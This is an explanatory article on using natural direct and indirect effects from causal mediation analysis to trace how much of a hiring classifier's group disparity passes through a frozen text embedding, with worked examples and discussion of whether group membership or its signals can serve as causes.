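# Natural direct and indirect effects for tracing allocation harm through learned embeddings

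## Allocation harm and classifiers built on embeddings

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for dividing a cause's effect on an outcome into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Natural indirect and natural direct effects are one way of defining these two parts. Fairness researchers apply the idea to automated decisions about people, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a hospital bed. Many of the classifiers behind these decisions take as input an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model has computed from a person's record, rather than the record itself. That model's developers usually trained it without any hiring, lending or medical decisions. When the classifier's decisions favour one group over another, researchers can use mediation analysis to measure how much of the difference passes through the embedding.

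### Two kinds of harm

Allocation harm, also called "allocative" or "allocational" harm, occurs when a system unfairly denies a group a resource or opportunity, such as a job interview, a loan or care. It is one of two kinds of harm from automated systems that Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach distinguished in 2017. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) describes their two terms as dominant in machine learning ever since. It gives the example of advertisers who target housing adverts by race or ethnicity, which leaves minority groups with fewer homes to rent or buy.

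Representational harm occurs when a system depicts or encodes a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or erasing way. Google Photos once applied the tag "gorillas" to an image of Black people. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that neither the tag nor the image would have been a problem alone. Representational harm can occur even when a system withholds nothing. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) imagine an applicant whom an algorithm marks as a credit risk but who still receives the loan. The applicant may nonetheless come away with a lower and mistaken opinion of themselves.

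Amazon's discontinued recruitment model shows how representational harm can lead to allocation harm. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, recount that the model was trained on data from years of mostly male hiring and penalised CVs containing terms associated with women. It encoded signs of being a woman as marks against a candidate, so women would lose places wherever recruiters followed its scores. Kate Crawford argued in a 2017 keynote, summarised in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), that representational bias lies at the root of all forms of allocation harm. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) repeats the argument with "often" in place of "all". This weaker version is easier to defend, because a shortlisting rule that deducts points for a long commute can shut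 out a group that lives far from the office without depicting that group in any way.

Writers disagree about where representational harm begins. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) say it occurs when a system's output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. By that definition, a stereotyped association inside a vector that nobody reads would do no harm until it changed an output. The wider definition above counts the encoding itself as harm. Under either definition, an encoder does not allocate jobs or loans by itself, so a second model is needed to connect it to an allocation.

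### Encoder, embedding and head

An encoder g is a model that turns a record X into a vector of numbers g(X), called the embedding. The simplest of the nine encoders that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared store one fixed vector of 300 numbers for each word and average the vectors of the words in an applicant's biography. More recent encoders compute a vector for each word from the words around it and then average those vectors.

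Developers can train an encoder without task labels, meaning without any record of who got the job or repaid the loan. They hide part of each input and adjust the model until it predicts the hidden part well. In text the hidden part is a word: BERT, the most widely used encoder of its type according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, learned by predicting a masked word from the words on both sides of it. In images it is a set of patches. A masked autoencoder, as *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) describes it, splits a picture into, for example, 196 patches, hides about three quarters of them and reconstructs the missing pixels. *Measure Less, Know More* (2026) applies the same recipe to tabular records, the form that most lending and medical data take. The encoder there receives the visible values together with a list of which values are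 hidden, so that it can tell a true zero from a blank, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the whole record. Training makes the average of

‖X − d(g(X̃))‖²

as small as possible, where X̃ is the record with parts hidden and d is the decoder. Afterwards the developers discard the decoder and keep g.

That formula has no term for a job or a group, but it rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps to fill in blanks. A person's gender helps a good deal when the blank is a pronoun or a first name, so an encoder can carry information about groups even if nobody gave it group labels.

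The head, h, is the classifier that turns the embedding and any other inputs into a decision. Developers train it with labels, which in hiring are usually past decisions. If they freeze the encoder, g, the labels influence only h, whereas fine-tuning adjusts g and h together, so the labels also influence the embedding. MIT's course notes *Representation Learning* make the general point that the prediction objective shapes the features of a network trained end to end. The frozen case is the relevant one here because only then is the embedding strictly free of task labels. "Label-free" refers to the task alone. Some popular sentence encoders have had extra training on pairs of related sentences, which is a kind of supervision but contains no hiring decisions.

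### A shortlisting system with a gap

Suppose a recruiter's system uses a frozen encoder to turn each applicant's CV into an embedding. A head combines the embedding with a few answers from the application form to determine whether the system shortlists the applicant. The recruiter trained the head on colleagues' shortlisting decisions from earlier years. The system shortlists 30 of every 100 applicants from one group and 20 of every 100 from the other, so the gap to explain is ten percentage points.

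Not all real systems follow this pattern. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats a simpler design as representative of current job matching. The software embeds both the CV and the job description, then ranks applicants by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The head is then a fixed formula that isn't trained on past decisions. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, describe recruitment systems with many stages, from retrieving candidates to supporting interviews, so a group can be disadvantaged before any head scores its members.

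The experiment by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys comes close to the example. They used FairCVdb, a dataset of 24,000 synthetic CVs in which every applicant has an unbiased suitability score, a score biased by gender and a score biased by ethnicity. They computed embeddings of the biographies in advance, added structured fields such as education and experience, and trained a network on the gender-biased scores, because a real employer would rarely have unbiased ones. Half of the 4,800 test applicants were women, but the network's top hundred contained only 19 to 25 women, depending on the encoder. The recall figures imply that the top hundred by unbiased score were 51 women and 49 men. The network's top hundred included at least 90 per cent of those men and at most 47 per cent of those women.

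### Why split the gap

A gap of ten points can arise in several places, and the right repair depends on where it arises. It may arise in the encoder, if g places equally qualified applicants from the two groups in different regions of the embedding space. The repair would then be a different encoder or a different way of training one. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) stresses that such associations enter a recommender before any ranking rule applies, but its audit also shows that the fault is hard to establish. Yadav compared men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions. Their average similarity fell from 0.78 in a base encoder to about 0.60 in a version fine-tuned by knowledge distillation, which trains one model to match the outputs of another. But the difference between the encoders was unstable, and sometimes changed sign, when Yadav re-centred the embedding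 space or removed its main directions of variation. The raw drop is therefore weak evidence that distillation made the encoder more biased.

The harm may instead come from the head, h. It may rely heavily on gender information in the embedding that another head would ignore, and it may also penalise something outside the embedding, such as a career break declared on the form. The recruiter could then retrain h or drop an input without changing the encoder. If the labels are biased, however, retraining will achieve little unless the labels are improved. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) notes that screening models often reflect institutional bias because they are trained on previous hiring decisions, and a new head fitted to the same decisions will tend to reproduce that bias.

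Finally, the gap may come from the applicants' circumstances. If one group has had less access to a qualification that the job requires, an accurate encoder and a carefully built head will still shortlist fewer of its members. Whether the employer may rely on that qualification is a legal and moral question, and Yu, Park and Moon (2026) give this as their reason for splitting gaps in CV scores in *PopResume*. They separate a "business necessity" path, which runs through job-relevant qualifications, from a "redlining" path, which runs through stand-ins for the group itself. Their split revealed problems in CV screeners that overall score differences had masked, which can happen whenever the effects along two paths have opposite signs and partly cancel.

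A gap can originate in one place and reach the decision through another, as the FairCVdb experiment shows. The gender bias originated in the labels, because the scores were biased. When Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used biographies without names, pronouns and titles but still trained on the biased scores, the ratio of women to men in the top hundred rose from 0.24–0.33 to 0.67–0.92. When they kept the original biographies and trained the layers above the embedding to discard gender, the ratio reached 0.35–0.70. The model could learn the bias in the labels only if its input contained some sign of gender, which the text embedding supplied. Mediation analysis measures the route by which a gap reaches the decision, so a large effect through the embedding would not by itself show that the bias originated in the encoder.

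### Causal terms and notation

One variable is a cause of another if changing the first, while leaving the rest of the machinery as it is, would change the second. A causal graph is a drawing of such claims: each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the shortlisting example the arrows A → X → M → Y trace a route from the applicant's group to the CV, from the CV to the embedding and from the embedding to the decision. A second route, A → W → Y, goes through the application form. The letters keep these meanings throughout:

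| Symbol | Meaning | In the shortlisting example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The group or its signal, coded 0 or 1 | The applicant's group, or a name that signals it |
| X | The person's record | The CV |
| g | The encoder | The frozen, pre-trained model |
| M | The mediator; M = g(X) when it is the embedding | The vector computed from the CV |
| W | Other inputs to the head | Answers on the application form |
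| C | Covariates fixed before A | The region where the applicant's parents lived |
| h | The head | The classifier trained on past shortlists |
| Y | The decision | 1 if the applicant makes the shortlist, 0 if not |

A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome, as the embedding is here. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them move together even if neither affects the other. If the two groups are ethnic groups, for example, the region where an applicant's parents lived may affect both the odds that the applicant belongs to one of them and the quality of the schools on the CV. Some of the association between group and schooling would then be due to region. Comparing applicants from the same region removes that misleading part of the association. Comparing applicants with the same embedding instead blocks one of the routes by which group affects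 the decision.

The observed gap is E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], where E is an average. If A = 1 marks the group with fewer places, the gap is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. This gap describes the applicants as they are, whereas a counterfactual describes what would have happened to the same person under a different condition. Y(a) is the decision an applicant would receive if A were a, and M(a) is the embedding the applicant would then have. Y(a, m) is the decision if A were a and the embedding were m. The total effect of A is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], which equals the observed gap when nothing confounds group and decision. Natural effects also require combining the decision under one value of A with the embedding under the other.

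For any applicant, the recruiter's files hold at most one of Y(0) and Y(1). With software, an auditor can observe something close to both by running the same CV twice under different names. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses a study of this type, in which researchers added 80 names signalling Black men, Black women, white men and white women to anonymous CVs and had three embedding models rank them for nine occupations. Such a test changes only the name and keeps the same schools, jobs and career breaks, which a person's group may also have affected.

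## How natural direct and indirect effects are defined

A researcher can measure how much of a cause's effect bypasses a mediator by holding the mediator fixed. If every applicant had the same embedding, any remaining gap between the two groups' shortlisting rates would have to come by another route. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explained why this method cannot isolate the indirect effect. A direct arrow from A to Y has no variable on it to hold fixed, so the direct effect remains whatever else the researcher fixes. Fixing the answers on the application form, W, would isolate the embedding's contribution only if the form were the sole other route, and the result would depend on which answers the recruiter chose. A year earlier, Pearl had regarded the indirect effect as having no operational meaning.

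Linear models had hidden the difficulty. Suppose that

M = αA + U₁ and Y = βA + γM + U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects M and Y. The direct effect is β, the indirect effect is the product αγ and the total effect is β + αγ, so subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves the indirect one. This works because a change in M has the same effect, γ, whatever the value of A.

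The method fails when the cause and the mediator interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives the extreme case of an outcome that requires both. The cause has no effect when the mediator is zero and its full effect when the mediator is high, so no single number can be called "the direct effect". Heads easily produce interactions. For example, if a head shortlists everyone whose score passes a cut-off, a small deduction for a career break changes the decision only for applicants whose embeddings had put them just above the cut-off.

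### Controlled and natural direct effects

Fixing the mediator at one value m for everybody gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

There is one such effect for each m, and they can all differ. Pearl calls this the prescriptive reading of a direct effect, because somebody prescribes the mediator's value. In the descriptive reading, each person keeps the mediator value that they would have had under the reference level of the cause, here A = 0. The result is the natural direct effect:

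NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The last term is E[Y(0)], since an applicant with A = 0 has the embedding M(0). The first term contains a nested counterfactual, Y(1, M(0)), which is the decision an applicant would receive if A were 1 but the embedding were what it would be under A = 0.

Pearl illustrates the two readings with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only together with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug does not work without aspirin. The controlled direct effect at a positive dose of aspirin is not zero, because the drug works at that dose.

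Controlled and natural direct effects inform different decisions. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer who hopes to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the natural direct effect. Patients would still take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts, so the drug's effect at one uniform dose of aspirin would not predict how well the new version worked. The drug's effect in a world without headaches would not predict this either, because the new version would remove only the headaches that the old one caused.

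Pearl's hiring example starts from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 ruling by a United States appeals court. The court said the central question in a discrimination case was whether the employer would have given the same treatment to someone who differed only in race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. Pearl translates this into a natural direct effect, with men as the reference group and qualifications as the mediator. The effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as women's while each man kept his own qualifications.

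In the shortlisting system, the natural direct effect is how much the shortlisting rate would change if every applicant kept the embedding they would have under A = 0, while everything else that depends on group, such as the answers on the form, changed from its value under A = 0 to its value under A = 1.

### The indirect effect

The descriptive reading has a mirror image, and this solves the problem of having nothing to hold fixed. To find the drug's indirect effect, Pearl withholds the drug and gives each patient the amount of aspirin that they would have taken under treatment. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin. In symbols the effect is

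E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

In the hiring example, the natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men's qualifications came to have the same distribution as women's. Pearl points out that if the law forbids employers to ask about gender, and nothing else reveals it, any remaining preference must act through qualifications. A legislator could therefore use the indirect effect to forecast the size of that preference before passing the law. Pearl's 2014 article compares gender-blind hiring with educational reform. Both are expensive, and the direct and indirect effects indicate which would reduce the hiring disparity more.

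James Robins and Sander Greenland had introduced the same ideas in 1992. They used the name "pure direct effect", which Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, explain as the effect a treatment would have if its influence on the intermediate variable were blocked. Robins and Greenland also saw that this effect is difficult to measure, because nobody can know how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment without treating that patient, who then no longer counts as untreated. The researcher would have to test the same people twice, and randomising two separate groups would not be enough.

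According to Pearl's 2014 article, researchers abandoned natural effects for nine years because of this limitation, until the 2001 paper gave conditions under which they can be determined from ordinary data. The limitation is smaller when A is only a name on a CV, because an auditor can swap the name and obtain both M(0) and M(1) for the same document.

### Why the reference levels must be opposite

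The total effect compares E[Y(1, M(1))] with E[Y(0, M(0))]. To split it, a researcher inserts a state between the two and measures the change on either side. With E[Y(1, M(0))] in the middle, the split is

TE = {E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]} + {E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]}.

The middle term cancels, so the sum is exact. The first bracket is the NDE, which holds the mediator at its A = 0 value. The second bracket holds the cause at 1 and is the form of the natural indirect effect (NIE) most often paired with the NDE. Using E[Y(0, M(1))] as the middle term instead gives a second exact split, with the indirect step first. Robins and Greenland called the first step of each split "pure" and the second step "total".

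| Effect | Formula | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect (NDE) | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | Mediator as under A = 0 |
| Total indirect effect (NIE) | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] | Cause at 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | Cause at 0 |
| Total direct effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(1))] | Mediator as under A = 1 |

The total effect equals the sum of the first two rows and also the sum of the last two, but in general it does not equal the sum of the two pure effects. Assuming aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the aspirin patient is an example. With treatment the patient takes aspirin and recovers, and without treatment the patient takes none and stays ill, so the total effect is a full recovery. But both pure effects are zero, because neither the drug nor aspirin works without the other. The total direct and total indirect effects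 are each a full recovery, so adding them would count the same recovery twice.

Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, calculate the first split for each of eight invented students who may attend a college preparation programme. The mediator is self-awareness and the outcome is college readiness, scored from 0 to 10. One student, Bo, would score 4 without the programme and 9 with it. If Bo attended but kept the low self-awareness of a non-attender, the score would be 7. Bo's direct effect is therefore 3 points and the indirect effect 2. For Bill, the direct effect is harmful, because the programme would lower his score from 6 to 5 if his self-awareness stayed the same. The rise in his self-awareness then brings the score to 7. Across the eight students, the direct effect averages 0.5 and the indirect effect 1.125, which add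 up to the average total effect of 1.625.

Authors name these effects differently, which can change a reported result. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" to mean the pure version, with the cause held at its reference level. Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues (2025), in *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*, define both versions of each effect and then use the pure direct and total indirect effects. They also call the total versions effects "on the exposed" and the pure versions effects "on the unexposed". These labels are easy to misread because they refer only to what is held constant, while all four effects are averaged over the whole population.

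Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the NDE. Pearl argues that this makes the two effects sum to the total by definition, and that the result is the indirect effect of the reverse transition, from A = 1 to A = 0, with its sign changed. The algebra is correct, but the objection is weaker than it sounds. In this difference, called the total indirect effect, the mediator still moves from M(0) to M(1), as it does in the total effect. The only difference is that the cause is already at 1, as it is for an applicant from the disadvantaged group.

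### A worked shortlisting example

In this invented example, the head uses an applicant's embedding only to check whether it lies in one region of the embedding space, which it treats as a "strong match". Let M = 1 if the embedding lies in that region and M = 0 if it does not. As before, A = 1 marks the group with fewer places.

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a strong match (M = 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
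| Shortlisting rate when M = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shortlisting rate when M = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Applicants with A = 1 are less likely to reach the strong-match region. Those who reach it are also less likely to get a place than applicants with A = 0 in the same region, perhaps because more of them declare a career break on the form. Outside the region, the two groups have the same chance of a place.

The example assumes that all these rates are causal. Changing an applicant's group, or moving an applicant into the region, would change the chances by exactly the differences in the table, with no contribution from a hidden common cause. Real shortlisting data can be interpreted this way only under strict assumptions about confounding.

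Each of the four averages combines the strong-match probabilities from one column with the shortlisting rates from the same column or the other one:

| | Embedding as under A = 0 | Embedding as under A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All else as under A = 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 |
| All else as under A = 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28 | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22 |

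The total effect is 0.22 − 0.34 = −0.12, a loss of 12 places per 100 applicants. If everything except the embedding changes first, the rate falls from 0.34 to 0.28, so the NDE is −0.06. Changing the embedding next lowers the rate from 0.28 to 0.22, so the NIE is also −0.06. If the embedding changes first instead, the rate falls from 0.34 to 0.26, a pure indirect effect of −0.08. Changing the rest then lowers it from 0.26 to 0.22, a total direct effect of −0.04.

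Both orders give −0.12. Adding the two pure effects gives −0.14, which overstates the loss by 0.02. This happens because the direct penalty applies only inside the strong-match region, where it lowers each applicant's chances by ten percentage points. It affects 60 per cent of applicants if embeddings are as under A = 0, but only 40 per cent if they are as under A = 1. Applicants whom the encoder has moved out of the region no longer face the penalty, but the sum of the pure effects still counts it for them.

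### VanderWeele's four components

The difference of 0.02 is called mediated interaction, one of four components into which Tyler VanderWeele divides a total effect. *Explanation in causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2016), a summary of his 2015 book of the same name, describes them as the parts due to neither mediation nor interaction, to interaction alone, to mediation alone, and to both together.

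The formulas are simplest when M is binary. Write I for the interaction, the amount by which the effect of A is larger at M = 1 than at M = 0:

I = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

In the example, the average of I is 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.1. M(0) averages 0.6, and M(1) − M(0) averages −0.2. Under the example's assumptions, multiplying these averages gives the average of each component.

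| Component | Formula for one person | Average in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at M = 0 | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Reference interaction | I × M(0) | −0.1 × 0.6 = −0.06 |
| Mediated interaction | I × [M(1) − M(0)] | −0.1 × −0.2 = +0.02 |
| Pure indirect effect | [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] × [M(1) − M(0)] | 0.4 × −0.2 = −0.08 |

The four averages add up to −0.12. The NDE is the sum of the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. Adding the mediated interaction to the pure indirect effect gives the NIE of −0.06, while adding it to the NDE gives the total direct effect of −0.04. The two ways of splitting the total effect therefore differ only in whether they count the mediated interaction as direct or indirect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes the mediated interaction in nested counterfactuals, using a formula that equals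 the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect.

In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) use three hypothetical medical examples to argue that mediated interaction, which they say analysts often treat as a nuisance, can provide useful information. In the shortlisting system, it is the part of the loss that depends on both routes. Its positive sign means the routes overlap, so the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the two pure losses.

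The first two components depend on the reference level at which the analyst fixes the mediator, which is an arbitrary choice. If the analyst fixes M at 1 instead of 0, the controlled direct effect becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 and the reference interaction becomes +0.04. Their sum is still −0.06, and the other two components do not change. In medicine, a reference level of zero often has a clear meaning, such as no cigarettes. An embedding of several hundred numbers has no such level, since a vector of zeros does not correspond to an applicant without a CV. The natural effects, which are sums of components, are therefore easier to interpret for an embedding than the controlled direct effect or the reference interaction alone.

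### Two answers to "how much is due to the embedding?"

In the example, the embedding accounts for either one half or two thirds of the harm, depending on which indirect effect is used. The NIE is −0.06 of the total −0.12, and the pure indirect effect is −0.08. Both figures are calculated correctly, and more data would not remove the difference.

Pearl describes the total effect minus the NDE as the part of the effect "owed to" mediation, because it would disappear if the mediator could not respond to the cause. He describes the pure indirect effect as the part "explained by" mediation, because the mediator's response alone would produce it. He calls these the necessary and sufficient components, respectively. In the shortlisting system, half of the loss is owed to the embedding and two thirds is explained by it.

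The two shares differ much more in Pearl's example. A training programme raises the exam pass rate by 46 percentage points, partly because students on it do more homework. Doing more than three hours of homework a week raises the pass rate from 40 to 80 per cent among participants, but only from 20 to 30 per cent among the others. The share of the gain owed to homework is 30.4 per cent. The share that the extra homework would explain without the programme is 3.5 points out of 46, or about 8 per cent, which Pearl gives as 7. The owed share is larger here because the programme and homework reinforce each other, whereas the explained share is larger in the shortlisting example because the two losses overlap.

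The choice matters in practice to a recruiter. Suppose the recruiter replaces only the encoder, so that applicants with A = 1 receive the embeddings they would have had under A = 0. Their shortlisting rate rises from 22 to 28 per cent, which closes six points of the 12-point gap. Now suppose the recruiter has already removed the direct penalty, for example by dropping the question about career breaks. That repair alone raises these applicants' rate from 22 to 26 per cent, leaving a gap of eight points. Replacing the encoder would then close all eight, two more than it does as the only repair.

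Nguyen and colleagues do not see having two answers as a weakness. They argue that expecting a single answer relies on an arbitrary assumption that the two routes do not interact. They advise choosing a split based on which effect is in doubt. If the analyst accepts that a direct effect may exist and asks whether there is also a mediated effect, they recommend the split that takes the direct step first, which gives one half here. By the same logic, an analyst who takes the embedding's role for granted and suspects an additional penalty elsewhere would take the indirect step first, which credits the embedding with two thirds.

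A third measure is how much of the gap would vanish if everyone had the same mediator value. VanderWeele discusses genetic variants associated with both smoking and lung cancer, and reports that eliminating smoking would remove almost all of their effect on the disease. That could be true even if the variants hardly changed how much people smoked, as long as they raised cancer risk mainly in smokers. In the shortlisting example, placing every embedding outside the strong-match region would remove the whole gap, but only by lowering both groups' shortlisting rates to 10 per cent. Placing every embedding inside the region would leave a gap of ten percentage points.

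Percentages become misleading when the direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions. Pearl cites a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. If the pill directly caused five extra cases per 10,000 women and prevented four by preventing pregnancies, the net effect would be one extra case, and the direct share would be 500 per cent. An auditor can avoid such figures by reporting the effects in places per 100 applicants and stating the reference levels used. For the shortlisting system, the auditor would report a loss of 12 places, of which the embedding accounts for six if the direct penalty is in force and eight if it is not.

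## What the cause is and where the embedding sits

The figures in the shortlisting example, such as the loss of 12 places per 100 applicants, compare applicants under A = 0 with the same applicants under A = 1. What these figures mean depends on what A represents. A may be the group an applicant belongs to, which can influence decades of schooling, work and pay before the applicant writes a CV. Or A may be a signal of that group, such as a name or a pronoun, which an auditor can easily edit.

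### Group or signal

If A is the group, M(1) is the embedding of the CV that the applicant would have written had they lived as a member of the other group, whereas if A is the name on the CV, M(1) is the embedding of the existing CV with only the name changed. The formulas for the natural effects are the same in both cases, but their values can differ greatly. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), which splits the effect of race on credit decisions, treats the group itself as the cause.

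Using the group as the cause creates two problems. First, people usually belong to the group from birth, so nearly everything on their record comes afterwards and is a possible mediator. That leaves little besides the parents' circumstances to serve as C. Second, the comparison may be the wrong one for detecting discrimination. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a thought experiment in which someone alters a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. Even if such a change made sense, it would not show whether an employer discriminated last week, because a person with a different life might never have applied for the job.

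Signals are easier to change. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*). A better CV also raised callbacks more when the name sounded white. Like other name swaps, the experiment does not measure any disadvantage that comes from unequal schooling.

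### Language as a mediator

Keith, Rice and O'Connor (2021), in *Text as Causal Mediators*, designed a study of why justices of the United States Supreme Court interrupt some advocates more than others. The cause is the signal of the advocate's gender, and the mediator is the advocate's language. The natural direct effect is the change in interruptions if the signal switched from male to female while the advocate still used language typical of a man. The natural indirect effect, which they define in its pure version, is the change in interruptions if the signal stayed male while the language switched to that typical of a woman. They deliberately report no results.

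Keith and colleagues devote much of their effort to defining the cause, and they compare seven versions. They reject gender as such, because it is a social construct that nobody can assign at random. They also reject the gender that a justice perceives, because a researcher can change what the justice sees and hears but not what the justice concludes. A researcher could instead fix every detail, so that "female advocate" meant one particular 40-year-old white woman in a black blazer, but researchers would learn little about gender in general. Keith and colleagues settle on a signal defined by hypothetical changes to the advocate's clothes, hair, name and voice pitch. For real data, they suggest recording whether the Chief Justice introduces the advocate as "Ms." or "Mr."

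This definition suits the direct effect better than the indirect one. In their diagram, an advocate's name and clothes affect what the justice perceives, while education and socialisation affect how the advocate speaks. Changing only the name and clothes would not change the advocate's words, so M(1) would equal M(0) and the indirect effect would be zero. Weinberger similarly argues that a prospective employer's perception of an applicant's race cannot explain the qualifications the applicant already has.

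With an embedding, a name does have an indirect effect, because the encoder computes the vector from the whole CV, including the name. The name may also change how the encoder represents the rest of the CV. Keith and colleagues warn that a justice who thinks a speaker is a woman may hear the same words as more feminine. Similarly, an encoder that computes each word's vector from the words around it can give "managed a team of six" slightly different vectors after different first names.

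Keith and colleagues also recommend mediators that people can interpret, such as hedging phrases, repeated words and topics. An indirect effect through hedging identifies a habit of speech that an advocate could change. An embedding is much closer to the "black box" treatment of language that they advise against. It consists of several hundred unlabelled numbers, so the indirect effect through it measures how much of a loss passes through the embedding but does not show whether the cause is a school, a verb or a first name.

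### The objection that groups are not separable causes

Natural effects require a change along one route from A to Y while the other routes stay as they were. This assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex and race violate this assumption. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it vanished within departments. Pearl's diagram of the case has an arrow from sex to admission and a second route through the choice of department.

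Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the tendency of men rather than women to apply for mathematics is part of what sex means in society, so the choice of department is not simply an effect of sex. They compare sex to religion. Belief in the resurrection is part of what makes someone Catholic, so it would be odd to ask for the effect of Catholicism with that belief held fixed. Likewise, they argue, changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department they would otherwise have chosen would change the meaning of both.

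Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also compare sex discrimination to an admissions officer turning away people with attached earlobes. The officer acts irrationally, perhaps unkindly, but nothing else in society depends on earlobes. They argue that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because sex is tied to so much else. The natural direct effect holds those other factors at the reference group's values, so they doubt that it measures anything morally relevant about the present world. They propose diagramming what makes up a group instead of what it causes.

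For a shortlisting system, this is a serious objection to the arrow from A to X but not to the later arrows. Nobody can change an applicant's group and rerun their life with all else equal. But the frozen encoder g and the finished head h are separate pieces of software, so an auditor can pass any record to g, or any vector to h, without altering the other.

### Changing the signal instead

Weinberger replies that experimenters need only change a signal of group membership, setting it to the value it would have had if the person had belonged to the other group. For example, a researcher cannot turn a forgery into an original, but can test whether authenticity raises a painting's price by telling buyers that a genuine painting is forged. The label matters only because labels usually track authenticity. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise chose names as signals of race. They used birth certificates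 to find names common among Black Americans, then surveyed people about how they perceived those names. They left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not reliably perceive either name as Black.

An experimenter can also block a signal. One study compared police stops during the day with stops at night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. The FairCVdb experiment applied the same idea to text by deleting names and pronouns from biographies.

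Weinberger accepts that the method fails when the list of signals has no clear end. After the 2016 presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, academics restaged it with actors of the opposite gender copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. A fairer test might have him smile less, but then the researcher must decide which other gestures to adjust. Embeddings make this problem worse because an encoder processes the whole CV, and a college, a sports club or a turn of phrase can signal a group, just as a name can. Changing only the name produces a CV with mixed signals, and the effect of that change may be larger or smaller than the effect of changing every signal.

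In a later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether signals can be isolated at all. Experiments have found that Black-sounding names also trigger beliefs about social class and criminal records. If such beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who holds them constant removes part of the effect of race. Holding them constant may still be justified, but the reason would be a moral view about which beliefs an employer may act on. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state and defend these assumptions, but they do not call tests of discrimination impossible.

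Mossé and colleagues also find the signal reply insufficient, but they keep race as a cause and treat it as a summary of lower-level features, as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, then crimson makes it peck, and so does red. Changing race then means changing the lower-level features that an explicit mapping assigns to it, and different mappings can give different verdicts. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity in another way. It uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which explain a different present by different starting conditions instead of an intervention.

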